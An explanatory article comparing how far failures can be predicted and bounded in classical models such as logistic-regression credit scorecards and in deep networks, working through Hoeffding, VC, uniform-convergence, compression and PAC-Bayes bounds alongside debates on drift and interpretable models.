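# Predictable and unpredictable failure: what can be guaranteed about classical statistical models and about deep networks

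## What it means to predict a model's failures

In machine learning, a statistical model is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Its adjustable numbers are calculated from past examples, not chosen by a programmer. Banks use such models to predict which borrowers will repay, hospitals to identify patients who may be getting worse, and car makers to detect pedestrians in camera images. All of these models make mistakes, and whether one is good enough for its job depends partly on how many it makes and partly on how much people can foresee about them.

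A common view is that failures are much easier to predict in classical models than in deep networks. Classical models, such as linear and logistic regression, have a limited and known capacity to fit data. Deep networks have many layers and usually more adjustable numbers than training examples. They are often far more accurate. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 26% to under 3%, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). But on this view, nobody can predict where the remaining errors will occur or why.

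### How a model comes from examples

The usual way to build such a model is supervised learning, which starts from labelled examples, cases with the right answer already recorded. For a lender, a case is a past loan and the label is whether the borrower repaid. The model has parameters, numbers that the fitting process can change. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on the examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, to reduce the loss.

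Logistic regression shows this on a small scale. It multiplies each fact about an applicant (income, debts, years in the job) by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It converts the sum *s* into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With ten facts, there are eleven numbers to fit. A deep network is built from the same kind of weighted sum. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a short survey from NASA's Langley Research Center, that each node acts like a small linear regression and that many networks have thousands of nodes in more than a hundred layers. Each sum goes through a simple non-linear step, and the result feeds the next layer. A network can have billions of weights.

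A low loss on the training examples is not enough, because a model can fit those well and still do badly on new cases. The important measure is its true error, the probability that it is wrong on a new case from the population it will be used on. Engineers can't observe the true error directly, so they set aside some labelled cases before training and use them only to measure error. If the model gets 50 of 1,000 held-out test cases wrong, 5% is a reasonable estimate of its true error.

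The estimate assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case, in training, testing and later use, comes separately from one unchanging population. Even the independence of the test cases is easy to lose. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, a philosophical study of when to trust a model's predictions, Scorzato points out that most research on deep networks uses a handful of popular datasets. A designer who has read papers about results on a dataset has already let it influence the design, and strictly speaking should not test on it.

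The "identically distributed" assumption fails whenever the cases in use differ from those in training or testing. This is called distribution shift, and the National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may omit some of the conditions in which the system has to work. Engineers may have generated the data in a simulator that differs from the real world. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients. Even a small shift can cause failure. The National Academies report that a drone-racing system beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the organisers altered the track slightly.

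### Failure and assurance

In dependable-systems engineering, a system fails when it departs from its specified or reasonably expected behaviour. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) gives the standard definition in this form, and the clause about expectations is especially important for learned models. An engineer can write down exactly what a fuel gauge should show, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels are a hummingbird. As Goodloe observes, the developer of a bird classifier may have many gigabytes of pictures and still no specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal. People recognise the failure when they see it, but they had no rule that would have identified it in advance.

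Assurance is justified confidence that a system will not fail in a stated way more often than a stated rate, such as once in a million uses. It is a stricter standard than quality. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the recent work that has made AI systems more reliable, but they deny that it amounts to assurance, because a system can improve every year without anyone having good reason to believe its failure rate will stay below a given limit.

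The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. The National Academies define safety risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when this risk is below what society will tolerate in that setting. They note that an error rate of 5% on ImageNet is considered excellent, while safety standards for critical software require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, since the first rate is per photograph and the second is usually per hour of operation, but the gap is so wide that the difference in units hardly matters. The Academies judge the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

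### Four meanings of "predictable"

An incandescent light bulb fails predictably in some respects and not in others. Manufacturers burn a batch of bulbs and record the hour by which half of them have failed, which is called the rated life. According to the Lighting Research Center, a university laboratory, two bulbs with the same rating can last for very different times even under identical conditions. A hotel with 400 new bulbs rated at 1,000 hours can expect to replace about 200 of them in the first 1,000 hours of burning, but the manager can't tell in advance which ones. Because engineers know that bulbs fail as the tungsten filament slowly evaporates, they can also predict that a hotter filament will burn out sooner, without testing a new batch.

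So there are four separate things to ask about a bulb or a model:

- Rate: how often does it fail?
- Inputs: on which cases does it fail?
- Cause: why does it fail on them?
- Change: what happens to its failures when conditions change?

For the hotel, a bulb's failure rate is nearly all that matters, because replacing a dead bulb takes a few minutes and a spare. A bulb with the same failure rate would be a poor choice as the only lamp over an operating table.

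Knowing how often a system fails is not enough to predict which inputs it will fail on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. The paper's measure of consistency requires running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten has a consistency of 1. If an agent instead has a 90% chance of success on every task, its consistency is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. Both agents succeed 90% of the time, but a user can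 learn which ten tasks to give to somebody else only with the consistent agent.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 through two sets of tasks, five times each, and found low consistency in all of them. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers also asked each agent to rate its confidence after a task. In recent models, average confidence was closer to the average success rate, but on one of the two task sets their ratings were no better than those of older models at separating successes from failures. A user of those recent models could estimate the success rate fairly well and still not know which answers to check.

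A model's overall error can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model stays the same. Learning algorithms tend to reach a low overall error by doing well on common cases and sacrificing accuracy on rare ones, as the National Academies explain. Suppose that a model is wrong on 2% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, and that rare cases make up 5% of the total. Its overall error is 3.9%. If the share of rare cases rises to 30%, the overall error becomes 13.4%, although the error rate on each kind of case is unchanged. Given the new share of rare cases, someone could calculate this figure from the two separate error rates, but not from the original 3.9% alone.

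Knowing why a model fails also allows predictions about cases that nobody has tested. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Its errors would have looked haphazard before this was discovered, but anyone who knows about it can predict that the system is likely to mistake a dog in the snow for a bear.

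### The contrast between classical models and deep networks

A logistic regression with ten inputs can separate good loans from bad ones only with a flat boundary, and this simplicity makes it open to analysis. Each coefficient shows how far, and in which direction, a fact about the applicant moves the prediction. Scorzato adds that the data determine the best coefficients uniquely, so nobody needs to know how the fitting started or in what order the examples came. The model's inputs are also measurable quantities, so its builders can state where it applies and withhold a prediction when an applicant falls outside that range. Under the i.i.d. assumption, mathematicians can also bound the difference between the model's error on the training examples and its true error before it is used on any new case.

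None of this carries over easily to a deep network. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the behaviour of a learned system is "developed experimentally", and that its workings are too opaque to give the understanding that justified confidence requires. They start from how engineers assure an aircraft's flight software. Testing alone would take impossibly long, so the engineers examine the design, showing that the requirements deal with the hazards, that the specification meets the requirements and that the code meets the specification. A moderate amount of testing then suffices. Engineers can't show the last two steps for a deep network, because it has only examples in place of a specification, and its "code" is a table of weights that nobody can read. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge some progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but consider it well short of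 what assurance needs. They would rather guard the network with a simpler component that checks its behaviour and can override it.

The National Academies similarly argue that a learned model should not be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. For camera images, coverage is hard even to define, because every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel. Existing methods are also poor at detecting such inputs. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, are a further problem. In one case, a change too faint for the human eye to see led a well-known network to classify a school bus as an ostrich. Scorzato notes that the network's stated confidence in such errors is often above 99%, so its output does not indicate the error.

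### The doubt about the contrast

Of the four questions, the theory that favours classical models answers only the one about the average error rate, and only while the population stays the same. If a lender's model is guaranteed to be wrong on at most 5% of applicants, those applicants could still all be recent immigrants. The guarantee also no longer holds if a recession changes who applies for loans or who can repay them. The National Academies make this second criticism of traditional machine learning in general, and it applies to logistic regression too. They write that the field has assumed a single, stationary distribution, and that its algorithms and "elegant theory" break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

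Readable coefficients and measurable inputs may help people predict which inputs a model will fail on, why it will fail, and how change will affect it, but they do so by letting people inspect the model, not through a theorem. Scorzato thinks the contrast is real but concedes that nobody can define any model's scope in a future-proof way. Physicists, for example, tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before finding where they fail.

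Deep networks may be more predictable than their reputation suggests. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that their seemingly strange ability to fit all their training data and still predict well also appears in simple linear models, and that decades-old theory can explain it. Some of that theory gives informative error bounds even for models with billions of parameters, because the bounds depend on how far the trained model can be compressed, not on how many parameters it has. If Wilson is right, error rates can be bounded for both classical models and deep networks, under the same i.i.d.-style conditions. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and we can infer little about individual inputs from a bound on the average error, whether the model is a network or a scorecard.

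It is also unclear where to draw the line between classical and deep models. Bloomfield and Rushby draw theirs between conventionally engineered software and all of machine learning, and they remark that support vector machines, an older method with no deep layers, are about as hard to assure as neural networks. "Classical" and "deep" are better understood as the ends of a range. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, lies between them. Scorzato finds it sensitive to details of the fitting process, like a network, but built on a limited set of well-defined inputs, like a logistic regression. Kernel methods, which predict a new case from its similarity to stored examples, also lie between the two ends. They include support vector machines and Gaussian processes. Wilson fitted a Gaussian process perfectly to images with deliberately wrong labels, and it still classified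 new images reasonably well, which is the behaviour that had made deep networks seem different from other models.

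## A credit scorecard with an error bound

A credit scorecard is a classical statistical model. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) quotes the British lending industry's guide, which defines a scorecard as a set of attributes with points for each. The sum of the points is the credit score. Suppose a lender's scorecard is a logistic regression with ten features, or facts about each applicant, and the lender declines everyone whose predicted probability of default is above a chosen threshold. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, a practitioner's account of credit scoring, explains that lenders can move the threshold to control how many applications they decline, and so balance profit against volume of business.

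The scorecard can be wrong in two ways. It can accept someone who defaults, or turn away someone who would have repaid.

### A bound from test cases

Before fitting the scorecard, the lender sets aside 10,000 past loans as a test set. Each test loan counts as 1 if the scorecard misjudges it and 0 if it doesn't, so the measured error is an average of 10,000 zeros and ones. If the loans are i.i.d., this average is probably close to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that it is far too low. For *n* test cases and any margin ε:

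P(true error − measured error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²)

The lender wants this chance to be at most δ = 0.05. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) = √(2.996 / 20,000) ≈ 0.012

With 95% confidence, the true error is at most the measured error plus 1.2 percentage points. If the scorecard misjudges 800 of the 10,000 test loans, the bound on its true error is 9.2%. The 95% means that if the lender repeated the test with many fresh test sets, the bound would fail for at most one in twenty of them. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a two-sided version, which also limits how far the true error can lie below the measured one. Its formula has an extra factor of 2, which raises the margin to 1.4 points.

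This calculation doesn't depend on the kind of model. A deep network tested on 10,000 new i.i.d. cases gets the same 1.2 points, so a held-out test set gives classical models no advantage. The margin is valid only if nobody uses the test cases to choose the model. If the lender tries 100 scorecards on the same test loans and keeps the best, any of the 100 results could be misleadingly low. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is misleadingly low is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total at 5%, the lender can allow each scorecard only a 0.05% probability, which increases the margin to 1.9 points.

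### A bound without a test set

The lender also knows how many training loans the scorecard gets wrong, but it can't use that figure in Hoeffding's inequality, because it chose the weights to fit those same loans. *Statistical Learning Theory* gives an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is +1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and −1 for the rest. A classifier memorises the training labels and outputs +1 for every other input. It makes no mistakes on the training data but is wrong on half of all new cases.

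One solution is to find a margin that holds for every model in a class at once, so that it holds for whichever one the fitting process picks. Mathematicians call this uniform convergence. The union bound, which adds up each model's chance of exceeding the margin, is enough for a class of 100 models, but a scorecard's weights can take infinitely many values, so the sum would be infinite.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a solution to this problem in 1971. Their proof uses a hypothetical second sample of *n* loans. If a scorecard's training error is far from its true error, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ too, so it is enough to study the decisions scorecards make on these 2*n* loans. Scorecards that make the same decisions on all 2*n* loans count as one. However many scorecards there are, they can produce only a finite number of patterns of decisions,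 so the union bound can add up the chances over those patterns.

The number of patterns depends on the capacity of the class, which the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. A class of models shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some model in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

With two features, a linear model is a straight line across a plane. It can shatter three points that don't lie in a row, but never four. The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* shows that when one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from those three. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

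The VC dimension of a linear model is one more than the number of features, so for the scorecard it is 11. The scorecard can shatter a group of 11 applicants in which one has all ten features equal to zero and each of the other ten has a different feature equal to one and the rest zero. The first applicant's score is the constant, which can be positive or negative. Each of the others scores the constant plus one weight that affects nobody else in the group, so the right choice of weight can put that applicant on either side of the boundary. The scorecard can't shatter any group of 12 applicants because, by Radon's theorem, any 12 points in ten-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing them) overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups.

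The scorecard has eleven adjustable numbers, ten weights and a constant, and its VC dimension is also eleven. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* warns that the two are not always equal, since some model classes with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

Scott (2006), in *CSCE 990 Lecture 4*, gives the resulting formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in a class of VC dimension *d*, fitted to *n* examples, satisfies:

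true error ≤ training error + √((*d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / *n*)

For *d* = 11, *n* = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the two terms in the numerator are 118.9 and 4.4. Their sum divided by 100,000 is 0.00123, and the square root is 0.035. The scorecard's true error is therefore at most 3.5 percentage points above its error on the training loans, again with 95% confidence.

### Why limited capacity makes the bound work

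The term *d*(ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) is the logarithm of an upper limit on the number of patterns. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension *d* can label *N* cases in at most (e*N*/*d*)^*d* ways when *N* is at least *d*. For the scorecard and 200,000 loans (the real sample and the imaginary one together), this limit is about 4 × 10^51, a 52-digit number. The number of all possible labellings, 2^200,000, has more than 60,000 digits.

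Scorecards can therefore match only a tiny share of the repayment records that might have occurred, so if one fits the actual record well, luck is an unlikely explanation. In the proof, the chance that any one pattern misleads shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, while the number of patterns scorecards can produce grows only as a power of the sample size, so the chance that any of them misleads eventually shrinks toward zero. A class that could produce every pattern would fit any record, even a random one, and a good fit would not be evidence of how it would perform on new applicants. Many deep networks come close to this, and the formula gives them an error bound above 100%.

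The price of this generality is a wide margin, as the two formulas show when applied to the same scorecard at 95% confidence:

| Number of loans | Margin if they are test loans | Margin if they are training loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 26.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1.2 points |

The lender needs about a million training loans to get a margin as narrow as 10,000 test loans provide. The training margin is wide because it has to hold for the worst model in the class and for any population. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) shows that a theory of this kind has to consider the worst model. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* adds that real populations are rarely the worst possible, so the two error rates often converge faster than the formula implies.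 The margin also depends on the details of the proof. The version in *Statistical Learning Theory* has looser constants and gives a margin of about 7 points, compared with 3.5 for Scott's.

In practice, a lender with enough loans to set some aside would rely on the test set. The VC bound is useful for planning, because the lender can calculate the margin before collecting any data. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains, the theory links capacity, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower capacity allows a smaller sample or a tighter margin.

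Neither formula guarantees a low error. A scorecard that misclassifies 30% of its training loans has an error bound of 33.5%, and it may fit poorly because it is so simple.

### What the form of the model shows

A linear model's weights also show how each answer affects the score, which an error bound does not. If the weight on debts is positive, each extra pound of debt adds the same amount to the total, and so raises the predicted risk, whatever the applicant's other answers. Gayler notes that lenders have to justify each predictor, operationally and legally, and that this is easier when its effect does not depend on the others. They also favour predictors that push the risk in one direction throughout their range. But Gayler points out that the predictors don't cause defaults, so the weights can explain an applicant's score without explaining why borrowers fail to repay.

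*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, a scorecard that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four conditions, such as two or more prior arrests, add one point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0%, a total of 2 means 73.1%, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. These risks come from the logistic formula, where the sum *s* is the total minus one. An algorithm chose the conditions and the points, but anyone can check a result by hand.

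The model's behaviour outside its data is equally easy to work out. Suppose no past borrower earned more than £150,000 and an applicant earns £1 million. The scorecard will extend the same straight line, and the predicted risk will fall further towards zero. The data can't show whether that is right, but the lender can foresee it and either cap the points for income or pass such applications to a person.

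The probabilities also show where mistakes are most likely. Suppose they are accurate and the lender declines anyone with a risk above 20%. Accepting an applicant with a 2% risk has a 2% chance of being a mistake, while accepting one just under the threshold has a nearly 20% chance. Declining an applicant with a 95% risk has a 5% chance of being a mistake, while declining one just over the threshold has an almost 80% chance, because about four in five such people would have repaid. On both sides, the chance of error is highest next to the threshold, so borderline cases are the best ones for a human to review. This depends on the probabilities being accurate, which the two bounds on the error rate don't guarantee.

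### What the bound leaves out

Even accurate probabilities don't identify which applicants will default. Of 1,000 accepted applicants with a 5% risk, about 50 will default, but the scorecard doesn't distinguish them from the other 950. A better model could distinguish some of them, but Gayler argues that there is a limit, because default also depends on what happens after the loan starts, including changes in the economy and how the lender handles the account.

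The error rate may also be the wrong thing to bound. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, studied British loans of which 8.86% went bad, so a rule that accepted everybody would have had an error rate of just 8.86%. A lender that loses far more on a default than on a lost customer needs a bound on the cost of mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality can provide one if no single mistake can cost more than a known amount.

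A more serious gap is that both bounds assume i.i.d. data. Scorzato distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which has a known distribution, from systematic uncertainty, which covers everything else, including unbalanced samples and inaccurate models. The margins of 1.2 and 3.5 points measure only statistical uncertainty. Estimating systematic uncertainty takes further assumptions, and data on more loans of the same kind won't remove it.

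Lenders have an unbalanced sample because they learn who repays only from the applicants they accept. Suppose the previous scorecard rejected 30% of applicants, and the new one is wrong on 5% of cases like those the previous one accepted. The new scorecard's error rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5% to 33.5%, because nobody knows whether the rejected 30% would have repaid. The industry calls this problem reject inference. Hand says the selection does no harm if the features include everything that helps to predict default and the model has exactly the right form, but thinks only "a brave person" would claim both.

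The sample is also old. According to Gayler, lenders have to wait at least a year for enough loans to go bad, and need more time to collect applications and build the model. A scorecard's oldest data are commonly three years old when it goes live, and it may then stay in use for another three years or more. The definition of a bad loan can change during that time, and a bound for one definition doesn't apply to another. Hand notes that lenders often count a borrower as defaulting after three months of missed payments, but might prefer four if the economy changed.

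### Drift and small gains in accuracy

Hand mainly argues that such changes can outweigh the small gains that more complex models offer. To show that added complexity brings diminishing returns, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, an old method that also draws flat boundaries, with the best published result on each of ten standard datasets. The baseline was a rule that put every case in the largest class. The linear method achieved at least 84.8% of the best method's improvement over that baseline on all ten datasets, and over 90% on seven. Complex models achieve the rest by fitting finer details of the data, which Hand expects to change first.

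The evidence on change comes from 92,258 personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997, with 17 predictors for each. Hand fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to the alternate customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. These were two-year loans, so the bank would have had to wait two years to learn how the first 5,000 turned out. By then it would have reached roughly its 40,000th customer, so it could have started using the tree only around the time the tree's lead began to fade.

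In *Comment*, the statistician Jerome Friedman (2006) disagrees with Hand's reading of the ten datasets. On more than half of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. If a machine that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman also denies that old methods are naturally better protected against drift. Most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and an analyst who expects change can use it to fit the data less closely.

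In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepts that the ratio of errors is a sensible measure for postal codes, where the population hardly changes. Hand also agrees that analysts should fit the data less closely when they expect drift, but replies that if they can't tell how much less, they have no reason to expect the adjusted modern method to beat the old one. Hand and Friedman were partly thinking of different work. Hand had lending and fraud in mind, while Friedman was thinking of science and engineering, where the underlying laws are more stable.

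Hand's loan data are suggestive but limited. They come from one bank and one type of tree, and they show a complex model losing its advantage over a simple one, not doing worse. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of failure. Hand answered that any single example would prompt someone to build an even more elaborate model for that case. Gayler, whose experience supports Hand, suggests a compromise in which a linear model is fitted first and a tree then predicts its errors. Most of the prediction then comes from the linear model, which is more stable, and this limits how much the combined model can deteriorate.

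### The case for readable models

Rudin goes further than Hand and argues that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box, a model too complicated for people to understand, and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them, built by a team that included her, won a prize from the company.

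COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, relies on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three simple rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain an error. For a ten-item scorecard, the figure would be about one in ten.

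Rudin argues that adding an explanation to a black box doesn't solve the problem. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and if it always agreed, nobody would need the original. People can also make a readable model more accurate because they understand it. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. By reading the results, the team found faulty data and false assumptions, and correcting them helped much more.

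Rudin suggests that accurate, readable models might be common because many different models often predict about equally well on a limited dataset, and a large enough collection of these probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture about typical data, and Rudin admits that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert time. For images, where deep networks are much more accurate, Rudin relies on early work that builds readable parts into the networks.

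Friedman's reply to Hand also raises a difficulty for Rudin. Two models can have the same error rate even if one gives much better probabilities, because the error rate depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. Lenders use the probabilities, so a simple model that matches a complex one on error rate may still be less useful to them. *Credit Scores* (2024) provides some evidence of this. It compares a widely used credit score with a new model of default and finds that the score puts a substantial fraction of borrowers in the wrong risk class, especially those with the lowest scores. But the companies behind such scores don't publish their exact inputs, and may restrict the models to keep them transparent and acceptable, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to simplicity. Rudin has proposed that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how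 accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would give lenders and regulators a direct comparison.

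## Networks that can memorise random labels

The scorecard's training error is evidence about its true error because a model with ten weights and a constant can match only a tiny share of the repayment records that might have occurred. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether deep networks have any such limit. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so there was no real pattern linking photographs to labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly.

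### The experiment

Most of the tests used CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers replaced every training label with one chosen at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". They kept the same networks, training algorithm and settings. Each network had more than a million weights.

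| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

With random labels, training took only slightly longer and training accuracy hardly changed, but test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels but classified only 0.11% of the test images correctly.

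When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased. The networks had learned the real pattern in the correct labels and memorised the random ones.

Engineers usually discourage memorising with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Regularisation doesn't explain the good results on true labels, because the networks in the table had no explicit regularisation and still did far better than guessing. With two kinds of regularisation, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels, although a weight penalty stopped AlexNet from fitting the random labels of CIFAR10.

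### Why a capacity bound becomes vacuous

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples with *d* inputs each. They order the examples along a direction in which no two share a position. Each hidden unit outputs zero below a threshold and a steadily increasing value above it, and they set the thresholds so that one more unit switches on just before each example. Only the first unit affects the first example, so they can choose its weight to give the right label. They then choose the second unit's weight to fit the second example, which doesn't change the output for the first, and continue through the rest in order. For the CIFAR10 images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

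Suppose a network sorts examples into two classes. If it can produce every possible labelling of its *n* training examples, it shatters them, so its VC dimension is at least *n*. Putting *d* = *n* into the scorecard's formula gives a margin of about √(ln 2 + 1), or 130 percentage points, for any number of examples that the network can shatter. Such a bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

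Better constants in the formula wouldn't help. Its proof compares each model's error on the training sample with its error on an imaginary second sample. If a network can fit any labels on both samples together, some setting of its weights is right on every example in the first and wrong on every example in the second. Uniform convergence needs a margin that covers every setting, so the margin can't be below 100 percentage points.

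Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure of capacity, has the same problem. It is calculated by giving the actual training inputs random labels of +1 and −1 and finding how closely the best model in the class can match them on average. A value near 0 means that the class can hardly fit noise, and 1 means that it fits noise perfectly. The random-label experiment measures this quantity almost directly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is about 1 for many networks, which again gives a trivial bound.

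The experiment also rules out a wider group of explanations. The small Inception network reached zero training error on both true and random labels, but its test error was 14% with true labels and 90% with random ones. Any bound on test error calculated only from the training error, the network's design and the training algorithm must be the same in both cases, so it must be at least 90% to hold for random labels. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, proposes as a general test that a measure must differ between the two cases to explain why networks do well on new data.

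A linear model with at least as many features as examples can usually fit any labels too, so depth isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel method exactly to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 1.2% of the test digits. The scorecard can't memorise random labels because it has only 11 adjustable numbers for 100,000 loans, not because it is linear.

### Counting only the networks that training finds

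Training may never reach most settings of the weights, but the random labels are evidence that the networks it does reach don't form a much simpler class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the random labels didn't produce a high training error, as they should have if the class were simple, because a simple class can't fit noise.

A narrower version of the reply is still possible, because training might reach complicated networks when the labels are random and only simple ones when they are real. A theorist could then apply uniform convergence just to the networks that training produces from real data. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, prove that even this can fail. They construct three settings, one of them a linear classifier with more weights than examples, in which the standard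 training method produces classifiers that are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of new cases. Even after they discard every classifier that training would not produce, the smallest margin that uniform convergence can give for the rest is at least 1 − ε. If every remaining classifier has a true error of 1% or less, the margin is at least 99 percentage points.

The margin is so wide because it has to cover all the remaining classifiers on the same training sample, including those that training would have produced from other samples. For a typical sample, one of these classifiers is wrong on nearly every example in the sample but right on almost everything else. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have "microscopic complexities". New cases rarely fall into these small pockets of error, but some samples can lie almost entirely inside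 them.

Such a classifier looks worse on the sample than it really is, which would not worry a lender. The theorem concerns two-sided margins, which cover errors in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter report that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in their settings, so a one-sided margin may not avoid the difficulty.

Their experiments show a related problem in ordinary networks. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different numbers of examples and calculated two published bounds that depend on the size of the weights. With ten times as many examples, the test error fell by almost two thirds, while the bounds grew almost fivefold. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches. The theorem also doesn't exclude useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation. The result therefore shows that uniform convergence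 can't be the whole explanation, without showing that every bound for a deep network must be vacuous.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound splits a 5% risk of being misled across all the models in a class, and the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing any data, an analyst can give some models a larger share, which narrows their margins and widens those of the others.

Compression bounds give the larger shares to models with short descriptions. Suppose a code can describe a trained network in *l* bits, and the network's share is δ × 2^(−*l*). Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ:

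true error ≤ training error + √((*l* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

If each of the small Inception network's 1.6 million weights takes 32 bits, the margin on 50,000 images is about 1,900 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would require describing the whole network in about 180 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. The description can leave out anything fixed before training, such as the random starting weights. With ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the description could be about 4.6 kilobytes for the same 10-point margin.

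This kind of bound passes the random-label test. If a network has memorised the labels of a set of images, running it on those images recovers the labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so almost no network that memorised them can have a shorter description, and the margin is at least 107 points. Real labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

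PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to a probability distribution over networks. The analyst chooses a prior distribution *P* before seeing the data, and training leads to a second distribution, *Q*. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give, for a loss between 0 and 1, the average true error of networks drawn from *Q* is at most their average training error plus

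√((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*)

The KL divergence, KL(*Q*‖*P*), measures how much *Q* differs from *P*. It is small if the trained networks were already fairly likely under the prior, and large if training had to pick out a very specific setting of the weights.

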